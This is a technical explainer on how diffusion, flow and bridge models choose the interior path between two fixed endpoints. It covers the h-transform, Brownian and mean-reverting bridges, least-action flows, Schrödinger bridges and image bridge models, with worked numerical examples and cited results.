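# What determines the path a generative model takes between two fixed endpoints

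## Paths, endpoints and learned priors

Most current image and video generators use diffusion or flow models, which researchers also use to produce molecular structures and robot motions. Many of these models can take two fixed states and generate what lies between them. For example, a user might give a video model a picture of a closed door as the first frame and a picture of the same door open as the last. Google Cloud's developer guide *Generate videos using first and last video frames* describes a service for this. The customer sends the model Gemini Omni a first frame, a last frame and a text prompt, and gets back a clip of three to ten seconds.

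Many sequences could connect the two pictures. A person could walk into view, turn the handle and leave again before the last frame. A draught could push the door, or someone on the far side could pull it. The door could open, slam and open again. The clip could also just fade from the closed door to the open one, without showing the door move. Most of these sequences would also fit a prompt such as "the door opens".

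The two given states are the endpoints of the path, and everything between them is its interior. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Conditional Source Distribution via Flow Reversal for Temporal Flow Matching*, use "interpolation" for generating the interior and "extrapolation" for continuing a sequence from its past alone. For video, interpolation is usually called generative inbetweening. *Destination-Conditioned Adaptation with Semantic-Geometric Alignment for Generative Inbetweening* (2026) points out that image-to-video models learn to extrapolate, so on their own they may drift away from the target frame. An interior also has to be judged as a whole because, as the same paper notes, frames that each look plausible can still make up a discontinuous sequence.

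### How diffusion and flow models generate

*An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026), a set of MIT course notes, treats every generated object as a long list of numbers. A video has one number for each colour channel of each pixel of each frame, so five seconds at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels take about 330 million numbers. Large models usually work on a compressed version. Real videos follow some probability distribution over these lists. Nobody can write that distribution down, but there are plenty of examples from it. Generating a video means drawing a new sample from this distribution, at least approximately.

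Diffusion models get at the distribution by way of noise. Let τ stand for denoising time, with τ = 0 for clean data and τ = 1 for pure noise; many papers run this clock the other way. Training takes an example x(0) and spoils it:

x(τ) = m(τ) x(0) + s(τ) ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, drawn independently for each coordinate, and the scale factors m and s make the noise more dominant as τ grows. A neural network is trained to predict ε from x(τ) and τ. Under a squared-error penalty, the best prediction is the average of the noises that could have led to this x(τ). Dividing this average by −s(τ) gives the score, ∇ log p(x, τ), where p(x, τ) is the density of the noised data. The score points in the direction in which this density increases fastest.

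The score is enough to run the noising backwards. If the noising is a random motion with drift f and noise strength g, then, as Ranganath and Singhal (2026), in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*, set out, the reverse motion from τ = 1 down to τ = 0 obeys

dx = [f(x, τ) − g(τ)² ∇ log p(x, τ)] dτ + g(τ) dW

where dW is a small burst of new noise. This is the stochastic sampler. The deterministic one follows the probability-flow equation, which halves the score term and leaves the noise out:

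dx/dτ = f(x, τ) − ½ g(τ)² ∇ log p(x, τ)

With an exact score, samples have the same distribution at every τ under both equations, although individual samples follow different paths. Under the second equation, the starting noise determines the entire result.

Flow matching does without the score during training. It joins an example to a draw of noise by a straight line, x(τ) = (1 − τ) x(0) + τ ε, along which the velocity is ε − x(0), and the network learns to predict this velocity from x(τ) and τ. Many such lines pass through any one point, so the best prediction is again an average:

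v(x, τ) = E[ε − x(0) | x(τ) = x]

To generate, a sampler starts from noise and follows v back to τ = 0. A rule called the coupling determines which noise goes with which example. The standard coupling pairs them at random, but Ranganath and Singhal stress that two couplings with the same endpoint distributions can lead to different velocity fields.

The paths from noise to data vary widely with these choices. *GenSBI* (2026) plots them for a toy checkerboard distribution, where one stochastic sampler produces tangled paths and flow matching produces nearly straight ones to the same kind of target. Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026) note in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* that noise can be added to any deterministic flow without changing its distribution at any moment, provided a score term corrects the drift. The choice of path is therefore largely a matter of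 numerical convenience.

The starting noise can still affect the quality of the output. Tu and colleagues ran a trained flow model backwards from real sequences to find the noise each would have come from. They then trained a second network to use the given frames or states to predict where such noise lies, and fine-tuned the flow model to start there. When the task was to predict future frames from past ones on KTH, a set of videos of people performing simple actions, the Fréchet video distance fell from 180.00 to 44.76. This distance measures how far the statistics of generated clips are from those of real ones. In planning for a robot arm, where the start and the goal are both given, the share of valid trajectories rose from 84.9% to 88.5%.

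### Two kinds of time

The clock τ has nothing to do with how long the door takes to open. Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, already warned of two "times" in their robot planner, and mixing them up is easy because both have a beginning, an end and something in between. Denoising time runs from noise to finished sample. Content time runs inside the sample, from the first frame to the last or from the first step of a plan to its goal. For the door, the two make a grid:

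| Denoising time (down), content time (across) | First frame | Middle frames | Last frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 | closed door, given | pure noise | open door, given |
| τ = 0.5 | closed door, given | vague shapes under noise | open door, given |
| τ = 0 | closed door, given | finished interior | open door, given |

A user who supplies the first and last frames of a video fixes the outer columns, which are the endpoints in content time. The same is true of a robot plan with a given start and goal, and of a molecular trajectory between two known shapes, where the columns are successive instants of physical time.

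Image-to-image bridge models fix both endpoints on the other clock. Their grid has a single column, with one picture in the top cell and its partner in the bottom cell. *Bridging Modalities on the Cortex* (2026), for example, builds a random process between two brain scans of the same person, with a PET scan at time 0 and an MRI scan at the final time T. The states in between are noisy mixtures of the two scans, not stages of anything that happened in the brain. The coupling comes from the data, since each scan has a natural partner. Both ends are known only during training. In the method Zhou, Lou and colleagues introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Bridge Models* (2023), the trained model starts from one given image and generates the other. Papers use "interpolating between endpoints" in both settings, so the phrase can refer to either clock.

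### The whole path as one sample

If a model's sample is a single frame, the intermediate steps in content time have yet to be generated. Diffuser, a planner by Janner and colleagues, avoids this by generating the entire plan as one sample. The plan is a table of numbers in which each column holds the robot's state and action at one time step, and the network denoises all the columns together. This helps because, when the goal is fixed, the right first action depends on the last state as well as the first.

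Reaching a goal then becomes inpainting, image researchers' term for filling in missing parts of a picture. Some entries of the table are known, and the model fills in the rest. Diffuser runs its ordinary denoising step, overwrites the known entries with their given values, and repeats until τ reaches 0. In the simplest version of the network, a single step links only neighbouring columns, so each step can make the plan consistent only locally, and it takes many steps for the endpoints to affect the middle.

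Another way is to train the model with the endpoints as inputs. Tu and colleagues do this for video interpolation, generating each frame from the previous frame, the last frame of the clip and the number of frames remaining. Generating frames in order loses nothing in principle if each step uses all the earlier frames and the final one. Using only the previous frame and the final one is more restrictive, because a half-open door looks much the same in a still whether it is opening or closing.

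Before anyone fixes the endpoints, a model of whole paths already assigns a probability to each path, and these probabilities are its prior. (Many papers also use "prior" for the Gaussian noise at τ = 1, which is a different thing.) Conditioning on the endpoints discards every path that does not match them and rescales the rest:

p(path | endpoints) = p(path) / p(endpoints), for paths that match

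Conditioning on the endpoints rules out paths that don't match them and divides the probability of every remaining path by the same number, so the remaining paths keep the relative odds the prior gave them. Suppose that, among clips with exactly these two door pictures as endpoints, the prior makes a person at the handle nine times as probable as a draught. After conditioning, the ratio is still nine to one. For random processes, Doob's h-transform does this conditioning by adding a drift, and Schrödinger bridges extend the idea from fixed endpoints to whole distributions at the two ends.

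The prior comes mostly from the training data, but the design of the network evidently shapes it too. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, and it could still produce V-shaped ones by joining familiar pieces.

One would expect the prior to influence the path more when the endpoints are further apart. *LumosFlow* (2025) offers limited evidence of this from video. Its model infers the motion between two given frames, and the average error of that motion rose from 0.823 at fourfold interpolation to 4.698 at twenty-four-fold. But things also move further across a longer gap, and that alone might explain the increase, since the gap grew sixfold and the error slightly less.

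### Guidance

Conditioning often works too weakly in practice, and samples then fit the prompt poorly. Guidance is a way of strengthening it during sampling. In classifier guidance a second network estimates how probable the prompt y is, given the noised sample x. Bayes' rule splits the conditional score into two parts,

∇ log p(x | y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y | x)

and the sampler multiplies the second part by a number w greater than 1. The prompt may be a text, a class label or a desired property of the result.

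Classifier-free guidance trains a single network to predict the velocity both with the prompt, v(x | y), and without it, v(x), by leaving the prompt blank for some training examples chosen at random. The sampler then follows (1 − w) v(x) + w v(x | y). Setting w = 1 gives plain conditioning, and a larger w pushes the velocity further in the direction the prompt changes it. According to Holderrieth and Erives, almost every AI-generated image or video relies on w of 4 or more, a heuristic whose samples are not guaranteed to follow the conditional distribution.

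### A draw, a most probable path and an average

Even with the prior and the endpoints fixed, a model might return a random draw from the conditional distribution, the single most probable path, or the average of all the paths at each moment. With random draws, a route with probability 0.7 turns up about seven times in ten. The samplers described above are meant to produce random draws.

In high dimensions, the most probable path can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, yet a real run will have about 600 heads. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2024) reports something similar in image models. A sampler built to find regions of high density returned blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which the search began. The training data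 contained no cartoons, and ordinary sampling practically never produces such images. On a set of face photographs, the likelihood the model assigned to an image correlated at 97% with how little information the image contained. These results are for single images, but the coin argument also applies to long videos, and a video model's most probable path between two endpoints might well be dull.

Averaging fails in a different way, because the average of several safe paths can be unsafe. For example, a robot might have to cross a room with a round pillar of radius half a metre in the middle. The routes in the training data are all safe, with half passing one metre north of the pillar's centre and half one metre south. At the halfway point, their average is the centre of the pillar. If 70% of the routes go north, the average moves only 0.4 metres north and is still inside the pillar. At 80%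 it clears the pillar by ten centimetres, on a line that no route in the data follows. A network trained with squared error to output the path directly would tend towards this average.

The velocity in flow matching is an average as well, so one may ask why a flow model does not also drive into the pillar. The answer lies in denoising time. Let y be the position of the route at the halfway point, +1 for north and −1 for south, with equal odds. Given a noised value x, the average of y is

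E[y | x] = tanh((1 − τ) x / τ²)

At τ = 1 this is 0 for every x, because pure noise carries no information about the side. For x = 0.5 it reaches 0.76 at τ = 0.5 and is practically 1 by τ = 0.2. A sampler that takes many small steps therefore drifts to one side early, and the later averages cover almost only routes on that side. A sampler that goes from τ = 1 to τ = 0 in one step lands at 0, in the middle of the pillar, whatever the starting noise. With two equal steps it lands at tanh ε, which is still inside the pillar for about 40% of starting noises. A sampler with too few steps can therefore produce a path through the pillar even when the data are sound and the learned velocity is exact.

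## The mathematics of a random process fixed at both ends

The conditioning formula gives the probability of each interior given both endpoints, but it does not generate an interior. A simulation builds a path forwards one step at a time, and each step must keep the final endpoint reachable. Doob's h-transform turns the formula into a rule for each step. Let t be content time, running from 0 at the start to T at the end, and call the unconditioned random process the reference process. The rule requires the reference process to be Markov, meaning that its next step depends only on its current state.

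### Reweighting the steps

Suppose a particle leaves A and enters corridor 1 with probability 0.9 or corridor 2 with probability 0.1. It then reaches B with probability 0.1 from corridor 1 or 0.6 from corridor 2, and otherwise ends at C.

Define h(x, t) as the probability of ending at B for a particle in state x at time t. It is 0.1 in corridor 1 and 0.6 in corridor 2. At A it is the average of these values, weighted by the chance of entering each corridor:

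h(A) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

The same averaging connects h at any state with h one step later. If q(y | x) is the reference probability of stepping from x to y, the h-transform replaces it with

q_h(y | x) = q(y | x) h(y, t + 1) / h(x, t)

The averaging property makes these new probabilities add up to 1. From A they are 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.6 for corridor 1 and 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 0.4 for corridor 2. Inside either corridor the step to B now has probability 1, because h is 1 at B and 0 at C. So 60% of the particles that arrive at B come through corridor 1. Under the prior, a particle in corridor 2 is six times as likely to reach B as one in corridor 1, but nine times as many particles enter corridor 1.

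The new step-by-step probabilities give the same distribution over paths as conditioning whole paths on the endpoint. In their product along a path, every intermediate value of h appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so these values cancel. This leaves the reference probability of the path divided by h(A), which is the conditioning formula.

### The extra drift

Most processes in this field move continuously. Let the reference process follow

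dX = f(X, t) dt + σ dW

where f is its drift and σ its noise scale. Over a short time δ the step u is Gaussian, with mean fδ and variance σ²δ in each coordinate. The h-transform multiplies the density of this step by h(x + u, t + δ) / h(x, t), which for small steps is close to exp(u · ∇ log h). Completing the square gives

exp(−|u − fδ|² / 2σ²δ) × exp(u · ∇ log h) ∝ exp(−|u − fδ − σ²δ ∇ log h|² / 2σ²δ)

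The result is a Gaussian with the same variance and a shifted mean. The conditioned process therefore obeys

dX = [f(X, t) + σ² ∇ log h(X, t)] dt + σ dW

The noise stays the same, and the drift gains a term equal to the squared noise scale times the gradient of log h. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) gives the full proof. A continuous process has zero probability of hitting a single point exactly, so for a point endpoint, h is the probability density of arriving there.

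An h-transform can also condition a process on events other than reaching a fixed endpoint. *Conditioning non-linear and infinite-dimensional diffusion processes* (Baker, Severinsen and colleagues, 2024) mentions conditioning a process to stay within certain bounds. Mirafzali and Marinescu explain that classifier guidance with w = 1 is also an h-transform, but its time variable is denoising time, and its h is the probability of the prompt given the noised sample.

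### Brownian and mean-reverting bridges

Brownian motion has no drift of its own. Its density of arriving at z from x is Gaussian with variance σ²(T − t), so log h equals −|z − x|² / 2σ²(T − t) plus a term that does not depend on x. The extra drift is

σ² ∇ log h = (z − x) / (T − t)

This is the velocity that would bring the particle to z in exactly the time left. The noise scale has cancelled. For T = 1, Singh and Lagun (2025), in *Latent Stochastic Interpolants*, write the position of the bridge at time t as

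X(t) = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁ + σ √(t(1 − t)) ε

with ε a standard Gaussian. The average path is a straight line, and the spread around it is greatest halfway.

A process pulled towards zero behaves differently. The Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process has drift −kX, where k is the rate of the pull. *Boundary crossing problems and functional transformations for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2022) gives its bridge from a to b. The average position is

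E[X(t)] = a sinh(k(T − t)) / sinh(kT) + b sinh(kt) / sinh(kT)

and the drift of the bridge is

−k coth(k(T − t)) X + k b / sinh(k(T − t))

If both endpoints are 1, T = 1 and k = 4, the average at the midpoint is 2 sinh(2) / sinh(4) = 1 / cosh(2), or about 0.27. The average dips because the drift at the start is −3.86, close to the −4 of the unconditioned process, so the particle first falls towards zero almost as it would without a fixed endpoint. As t approaches T, the drift approaches the Brownian formula, (b − X) / (T − t), and carries the particle back up.

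*Random Young diagrams in a Rectangular Box* (2010) derives the covariance by tying the process down at one end. For σ = 1, this covariance gives a standard deviation of 0.35 at the midpoint, compared with 0.5 for the Brownian bridge. The process's average position at the midpoint is 0.27, which is rather unusual for the Brownian bridge, whose chance of being there or lower is about 7%.

For Gaussian processes like these, we can also build a bridge without computing h. We run the process freely, measure how far it misses the endpoint, and correct the path at each time t by a predetermined fraction of the miss. For the mean-reverting process, that fraction is sinh(kt) / sinh(kT). *Sample path deviations of the Wiener and the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process* (2010) shows that this construction has the same distribution as the solution of the equation with the extra drift. Nonlinear processes generally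 have no such shortcut.

### Deterministic flows and least action

A deterministic flow, dx/dt = v(x, t), has no spread at all. If v is smooth enough, exactly one path passes through each starting point, so fixing the start already fixes the interior and the end. The function h is then 1 at points that flow into the desired end and 0 everywhere else, and log h has no gradient to steer by. (A deterministic video sampler runs on the denoising clock, so its interiors still vary with the starting noise.)

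With a flow in content time, then, whoever designs the model has to choose the interior before training. Flow matching usually takes a straight line. Du, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Lagrangian Flow Matching*, make the choice explicit by borrowing the principle of least action from mechanics. They give every path γ an action

S = ∫ L(γ(t), γ′(t)) dt, taken from t = 0 to t = 1

and use the path with the lowest action among those that join the two endpoints. The function L, called the Lagrangian, depends on position x and velocity v. (The Onsager–Machlup action of molecular work is a different quantity, tied to the probability of a path.)

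To find the minimum, add a small detour to the path that vanishes at both ends. At the best path no such detour can change S to first order. Integrating by parts turns this condition into the Euler–Lagrange equation:

d/dt (∂L/∂v) = ∂L/∂x

If L = ½v², the equation reads γ″ = 0 and the path is a straight line at constant speed. The harmonic choice is L = ½v² − ½ω²x², which gives γ″ = −ω²γ and

γ(t) = [sin(ω(1 − t)) x₀ + sin(ωt) x₁] / sin ω

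For ω = π/2, the path becomes cos(πt/2) x₀ + sin(πt/2) x₁. With both endpoints at 1, the midpoint is √2, or about 1.41. The path bulges outwards because the position term has a minus sign, so distance from zero lowers the action. The frequency ω has to stay below π for the action to have a minimum. Above π, a detour shaped like sin(πt) lowers the position term by more than it raises the speed term, so larger and larger detours lower the action without limit.

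All three examples have the same two endpoints:

| Reference or path rule | Equation for the average path | Midpoint | Standard deviation there (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-reverting process, k = 4 | m″ = 16 m | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Brownian motion | m″ = 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmonic path, ω = π/2 | m″ = −(π²/4) m | 1.41 | 0 |

The two bridges are random, whereas the harmonic path is fixed once its endpoints are. The bridges' average paths belong to the same family as the harmonic path, with midpoints of 1 / cosh(k/2) and 1 for the bridges and 1 / cos(ω/2) for the harmonic path. Knowing only that a path starts and ends at 1 gives no reason to prefer a midpoint of 0.27 to one of 1.41, so choosing between them requires knowledge of the process in between.

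Flow matching also needs a coupling, which pairs starting points with endpoints. For the harmonic family, Du and colleagues prove that the pairing with the lowest total action is the same for every ω between 0 and π. Changing ω within this range therefore bends the paths without changing which points they join. They tested the method on images, where the path runs from noise to data, and on single-cell data, where t is the time between measurements.

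### When the ends are whole distributions

In 1931 and 1932 Erwin Schrödinger considered a large cloud of independent Brownian particles observed at two times. At the second time the cloud has an unexpected shape, and he asked how it had most likely got there. In modern terms, a Schrödinger bridge is the distribution P over paths that has the smallest relative entropy with respect to a reference distribution Q, among those with the prescribed start and end distributions. Relative entropy, KL(P ‖ Q), is the average of log(P/Q) over paths drawn from P, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree.

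The solution has a simple structure: it is a mixture of the reference process's own bridges. Tang's proof splits the probability of a path into the probability of its two ends and the probability of its interior given those ends. If π(x₀, x_T) is the coupling of the ends under P, and Q_ends is the joint distribution of the ends under Q, the logarithm splits too:

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(π ‖ Q_ends) + average over π of KL(P(· | x₀, x_T) ‖ Q(· | x₀, x_T))

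Both terms are at least zero. The prescribed distributions restrict only π, so the second term can be zero, which happens exactly when P uses the reference bridge for every pair of ends. Minimising the first term then determines the coupling.

In the corridor example, only 15% of particles reach B under the reference process. Suppose an observer finds half of them at B and half at C. Of those at B, 60% still came through corridor 1. Of those at C, the share is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.85, or 95%. The overall share using corridor 1 has fallen from 90% to 78%, but only because more particles ended at B. If particles bound for B had switched corridors, data on the two end distributions alone could not reveal it.

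With several starting points, fixing the start and end distributions generally leaves more than one possible coupling. For example, half the particles might start in an upper room and half in a lower one, and each might have a 0.8 probability of ending in the room where it started. If 80% of all particles are then required to end in the upper room, the Schrödinger bridge multiplies each particle's odds of ending there by about 7, wherever it started. The probability of ending there rises from 0.8 to 0.97 for particles from the upper room and from 0.2 to 0.63 for those from the lower room.

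In general, the optimal coupling is the reference coupling multiplied by one factor that depends on the start and one that depends on the end. *Gaussian entropic optimal transport* (Akyildiz, Del Moral and Miguez, 2025) notes that these factors rarely have a formula, but derives one for Gaussian models. Sinkhorn's algorithm approximates the factors by alternately correcting the start and end distributions. An optimal coupling exists if at least one coupling with the required start and end distributions has finite relative entropy with respect to the reference.

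Some models with "bridge" in their names do not have this structure after training. *Non-Denoising Forward-Time Diffusions* (Peluchetti, 2021) starts from a mixture of bridges over any coupling and constructs a single diffusion with the same distribution at each moment. The diffusion's drift at a point is the average of the drifts of the bridges that pass through it. Where bridges cross, a particle may arrive along one and leave along another, which can change both the pairing of endpoints and the distribution of paths between a given pair. Neither changes under the Schrödinger coupling, because that mixture is already a Markov process. It is an h-transform of the reference process, where h at time T is the factor of the coupling that depends on the final endpoint.

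### Adding a running cost

So far only the ends have affected the odds. A running cost c(x, t) acts on the interior: it multiplies the probability of each path by

exp(−∫ c(X(t), t) dt)

and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. One can picture something removing particles at rate c. The exponential is the probability of surviving the trip, and the reweighted process consists of the particles that survive and also reach the end.

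The function h now has to include survival. Over a short time δ, a particle at x survives with probability 1 − cδ and then has the average value of h at its new position. Expanding this to first order in δ gives the backward equation

∂h/∂t + f · ∇h + ½σ² Δh = c h

where Δ is the sum of second derivatives. The equation runs backwards from the known values of h at time T. This is the Feynman–Kac formula, and with c = 0 it is the equation for the ordinary h-transform. The extra drift is still σ² ∇ log h.

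If corridor 1 carries a total penalty of 2, a fraction e⁻² of its particles survives, or 13.5%. The route through corridor 1 to B then has weight 0.09 × 0.135 = 0.012, while the route through corridor 2 keeps its weight of 0.06. Corridor 1's share of the total weight drops from 60% to about 17%.

An equivalent way to arrive at 17% is to solve a minimization problem. Suppose a controller can change the particle's probabilities but must make it reach B every time. The controller minimizes the relative entropy between the new paths and the reference paths, plus the average penalty. Keeping the 60–40 split gives a relative entropy of 1.90 and an average penalty of 1.20, for a total of 3.10. Sending every path through corridor 2 avoids the penalty but gives a relative entropy of 2.81. The split of 17% and 83% gives the lowest possible total, 2.63, which equals −log h(A).

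Noble, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Twisted Schrödinger Bridge Matching*, use the same equivalence for Brownian motion with c = V/σ². For a diffusion, the relative entropy is the average of ∫ |u|² dt / 2σ², where u is the extra drift. Multiplying everything by σ² leaves the problem of minimising the average of ∫ (½|u|² + V) dt. They also find an explicit form for the drift. If the end is fixed at z, it is the average, over the continuations of the path from X(t), of

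(z − X(t)) / (T − t) − (1 / (T − t)) ∫ (T − s) ∇V(X(s)) ds, taken from s = t to s = T

The first part is the Brownian bridge. The second part pushes the particle away from penalties it would otherwise incur later, and gives more weight to those that come sooner.

With fixed endpoints, Brownian motion with a quadratic penalty V = ½k²x² is exactly the mean-reverting bridge with rate k. For k = 4 the penalty is 8x², and it lowers the average midpoint from 1 to 0.27. A designer can therefore influence the path between the endpoints through either the reference process or a penalty, and the resulting paths alone are not enough to tell which was used. The factorisation of Schrödinger bridges still holds with the penalised process as the new reference. The penalty changes the bridges, while the end distributions still change only the coupling.

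### Paths without prior probability

Reweighting multiplies probabilities, so it cannot make a zero probability positive. If the reference process never enters corridor 2, every particle that reaches B has come through corridor 1. A finite penalty on corridor 1, however large, then shrinks the weights of all available paths by the same factor. Rescaling cancels that factor, so corridor 1's share remains 100%. An infinite penalty leaves no available path, and h(A) becomes 0.

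A penalty on dangerous intermediate states can help only if the prior includes a safe path between the same endpoints. In theory, Brownian motion always does, because it gives some probability to a narrow tube around any continuous path between them. A deterministic flow has only one path between fixed endpoints, so a penalty cannot shift it to a safer one.

A very small prior probability causes a different problem. If the particle enters corridor 2 once in a million attempts, a penalty of about 12 on corridor 1 is enough to split the arrivals at B evenly, because the necessary penalty grows only logarithmically as corridor 2 becomes rarer. But running the reference process and keeping only the paths that survive would take around 820,000 runs for each path kept. The mathematical result is still correct, but a sampler limited to a realistic number of runs may never find the safe corridor.

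### Why h is hard to compute

h has a formula for linear processes with Gaussian noise, but generally not for a nonlinear process whose drift is a neural network. Tang points out that every step of simulating the bridge requires the density of reaching the end from the current state. Solving the backward equation on a grid with only ten values per coordinate would take 10¹⁴ grid points for a robot arm with seven joint angles and seven velocities. Counting how many free simulations reach the end is also impractical in high dimensions, because almost none do, and a count of zero gives no gradient.

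Baker and colleagues describe an older approximation that takes h from a simpler process. It replaces the unknown density with that of Brownian motion or another linear process, simulates paths with the resulting drift, and then weights each path by the ratio of its true to its simulated probability. With enough paths the weights remove the error, but this can require a very large number if the simple process sends nearly every path down one corridor while paths of the true process often take the other.

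A second approach learns the missing gradient. It simulates the nonlinear process freely from the start and trains a network on the score of the process's distribution at each time. The reversed process then runs from the desired end back to the original start, tracing the bridge in reverse. A further round of training gives the forward version. Baker and colleagues use this method to condition a random process to move between the outlines of two butterfly species, *Papilio polytes* and *Parnassius honrathi*. They represent each outline by Fourier coefficients and learn the score in those coordinates. Because the training paths come from the unconditioned process, the learned drift should be least reliable for endpoints that this process seldom reaches.

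Relaxing the endpoint also helps. Baker and colleagues can condition the process to finish near a target, with a Gaussian penalty on the remaining distance. This makes h smoother and allows for errors in the observed endpoint.

With a running cost, even Brownian bridges usually become intractable. Noble and colleagues fit a simpler family of bridges that are Gaussian at each moment, with a mean and spread that change smoothly over time. A single Gaussian cannot represent a split between two separate corridors, and the type of relative entropy they minimise tends to favour covering one corridor well. They mention mixtures as a remedy. They compared their method with the earlier Generalized Schrödinger Bridge Matching on simulated crowds that had to pass through a narrow neck. In two dimensions, their method had a lower total cost (53.1 against 69.2) but a higher error in the end distribution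 (0.16 against 0.008). In practice, an approximate solver may therefore improve the path between the endpoints but match the end distribution less accurately, although the exact theory keeps both endpoint constraints.

If one-way functions exist, no general method can be both fast and accurate. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. Mirafzali and Marinescu report that, under this assumption, a diffusion model can sample some distributions quickly, but even approximate sampling takes more than polynomial time once the samples must fit a slightly noisy linear measurement. The first and last frames of a clip, with a little noise added, are such a measurement. The proof uses distributions built to be hard, so it doesn't set this limit for natural videos or molecules, where the quality of an approximation has to be tested by experiment.

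## Between two images: bridge models, noise interpolation and shortest paths

Image translation and morphing both involve a pair of images. In translation, the model receives one image and has to produce its partner, such as the photograph that matches an outline drawing. In morphing, the user supplies both images and wants the ones in between. Researchers can compare a translation with the correct image, but a morph between a cat and a teapot has no correct version to compare it with.

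### Bridge models for paired images

Image bridge models use a linear reference process, for which the h-transform has a formula. Zhou and colleagues train their model on pairs such as a drawing of a handbag and a photograph of the same handbag. Denoising time τ runs from the photograph at τ = 0 to the drawing at τ = 1. Their simplest reference process has no drift and only adds noise. If r is the share of its total noise variance that it has added by time τ, the bridge is at

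x(τ) = (1 − r) photograph + r drawing + S √(r(1 − r)) ε

where S is the standard deviation of all the noise the process adds. This is the Brownian bridge with r in place of t.

Each training step picks a pair and a time, computes such a state, and trains the network to predict the photograph from the state, the time and the drawing. The best prediction is again an average, here of all photographs that fit both the drawing and the noisy state. A short formula turns this prediction into the score of the states given the drawing alone. The sampler uses this score because the photograph is unknown during sampling. It starts at the drawing and runs τ down to 0.

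At r = ½, each pixel is the average of the corresponding pixels in the drawing and the photograph, plus noise. A half-coloured sketch would be a more meaningful halfway state, but the formula doesn't produce one. The model's designer chooses the formula for the intermediate states before training, and the data determine only which photographs go with which drawing. The training penalty doesn't measure whether the intermediate states look like pictures.

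Bridge models also need more randomness during sampling than ordinary diffusion models do. An ordinary model starts from random noise, so even a deterministic sampler produces varied images. A bridge model starts from the drawing, so a deterministic sampler would return only one image per drawing, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this image can be a blurred average. Their sampler adds noise during part of each step. Replacing a standard deterministic sampler with it lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the image counterpart of the Fréchet video distance, from 11.19 to 1.83 on handbags and from 91.07 to 4.43 on outdoor scenes, which the model generates from maps of surface orientation.

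In *Bidirectional Diffusion Bridge Models*, Kieu, Do and colleagues (2025) found more evidence of averaging. They trained one network to translate in both directions by hiding one of the two endpoints at random, and compared it with rectified flow, a deterministic method. Rectified flow had an FID of 8.63 for turning photographs of shoes into drawings, but 43.17 for the reverse. Many different shoes have nearly the same outline, so the learned velocity points towards their average. The random bridge scored 0.98 and 1.06 on the same tasks. Both papers compute FID on training images, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the methods work on new drawings.

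### What the reference process changes

If learning and sampling were exact, the choice of reference process would affect only the path between the endpoints. The training pairs determine the coupling between drawings and photographs, and the network receives the drawing as input at every step, so the reversed process produces photographs in the right proportions for any choice of bridge. Any difference in measured quality must therefore come from errors in learning or sampling.

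Zhou and colleagues compared the process without drift to a mean-reverting one, which shrinks the image towards zero as it adds noise. The mean-reverting process produced more realistic images as a set, with a better FID (1.83 against 2.93 on handbags and 4.43 against 8.51 on outdoor scenes). But on average its images were less like the particular photographs they should have matched, with a higher mean squared pixel error (0.040 against 0.013 on handbags and 0.084 against 0.011 on outdoor scenes).

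Kieu and colleagues kept a Brownian bridge and varied only its noise, with variance k t(1 − t) for t between 0 and 1. They measured FID and also LPIPS, a distance that compares images by the features a recognition network extracts from them and is meant to track human judgements of similarity. Diversity here is the average standard deviation of a pixel across several photographs generated from one drawing. For shoes they found:

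| Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 4.61 | 6.90 | 7.26 | 7.81 |
| FID (lower is better) | 2.07 | 1.06 | 2.35 | 3.52 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

They suggest that too little noise leaves too much of the drawing in place, while too much noise spreads the training states so widely that the network has trouble learning them. An exact model would show the same diversity for every k, so at most one of the four diversity figures can be right.

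The reference process doesn't have to be Brownian. *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models* (Goria, Mengütürk and colleagues, 2025) defines bridges for processes that jump or that can only increase. If the second image is brighter than the first in every pixel, an increasing process would keep each pixel between its two given values, whereas a Brownian bridge often goes outside that range. The paper gives training and sampling algorithms for three jump processes. Its experiments generate handwritten digits and small photographs from noise using only the Brownian case, so whether the other processes give better images is still untested.

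### Softening the endpoint

The drift of a Brownian bridge, (z − x) / (T − t), has a denominator that shrinks to zero at the endpoint. *SDDBMs* (Qi, He and Liu, 2026) proves that any process with a linear drift and bounded coefficients ends in a Gaussian with some spread, whose centre still depends on where the process started. Hitting a point exactly therefore requires coefficients that grow without limit. In image translation, this growth occurs at the given image, where sampling begins, so samplers have to start slightly to one side of it.

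The remedy is to condition on ending near z instead of at z. If the weight on final positions is a Gaussian around z with standard deviation ρ, the extra drift of Brownian motion with noise scale σ becomes

σ² (z − x) / (σ²(T − t) + ρ²)

which stays finite at t = T. But the weight is not the final distribution. The process ends in the product of the weight and its own unconditioned distribution, so it falls short of z. With σ = T = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a process that starts at 0 and aims for 1 ends at 0.8 on average. Qi and colleagues correct this by aiming past the target, at 1.25 in this example. They also show that UniDB, an earlier soft method, amounts to the version without the correction.

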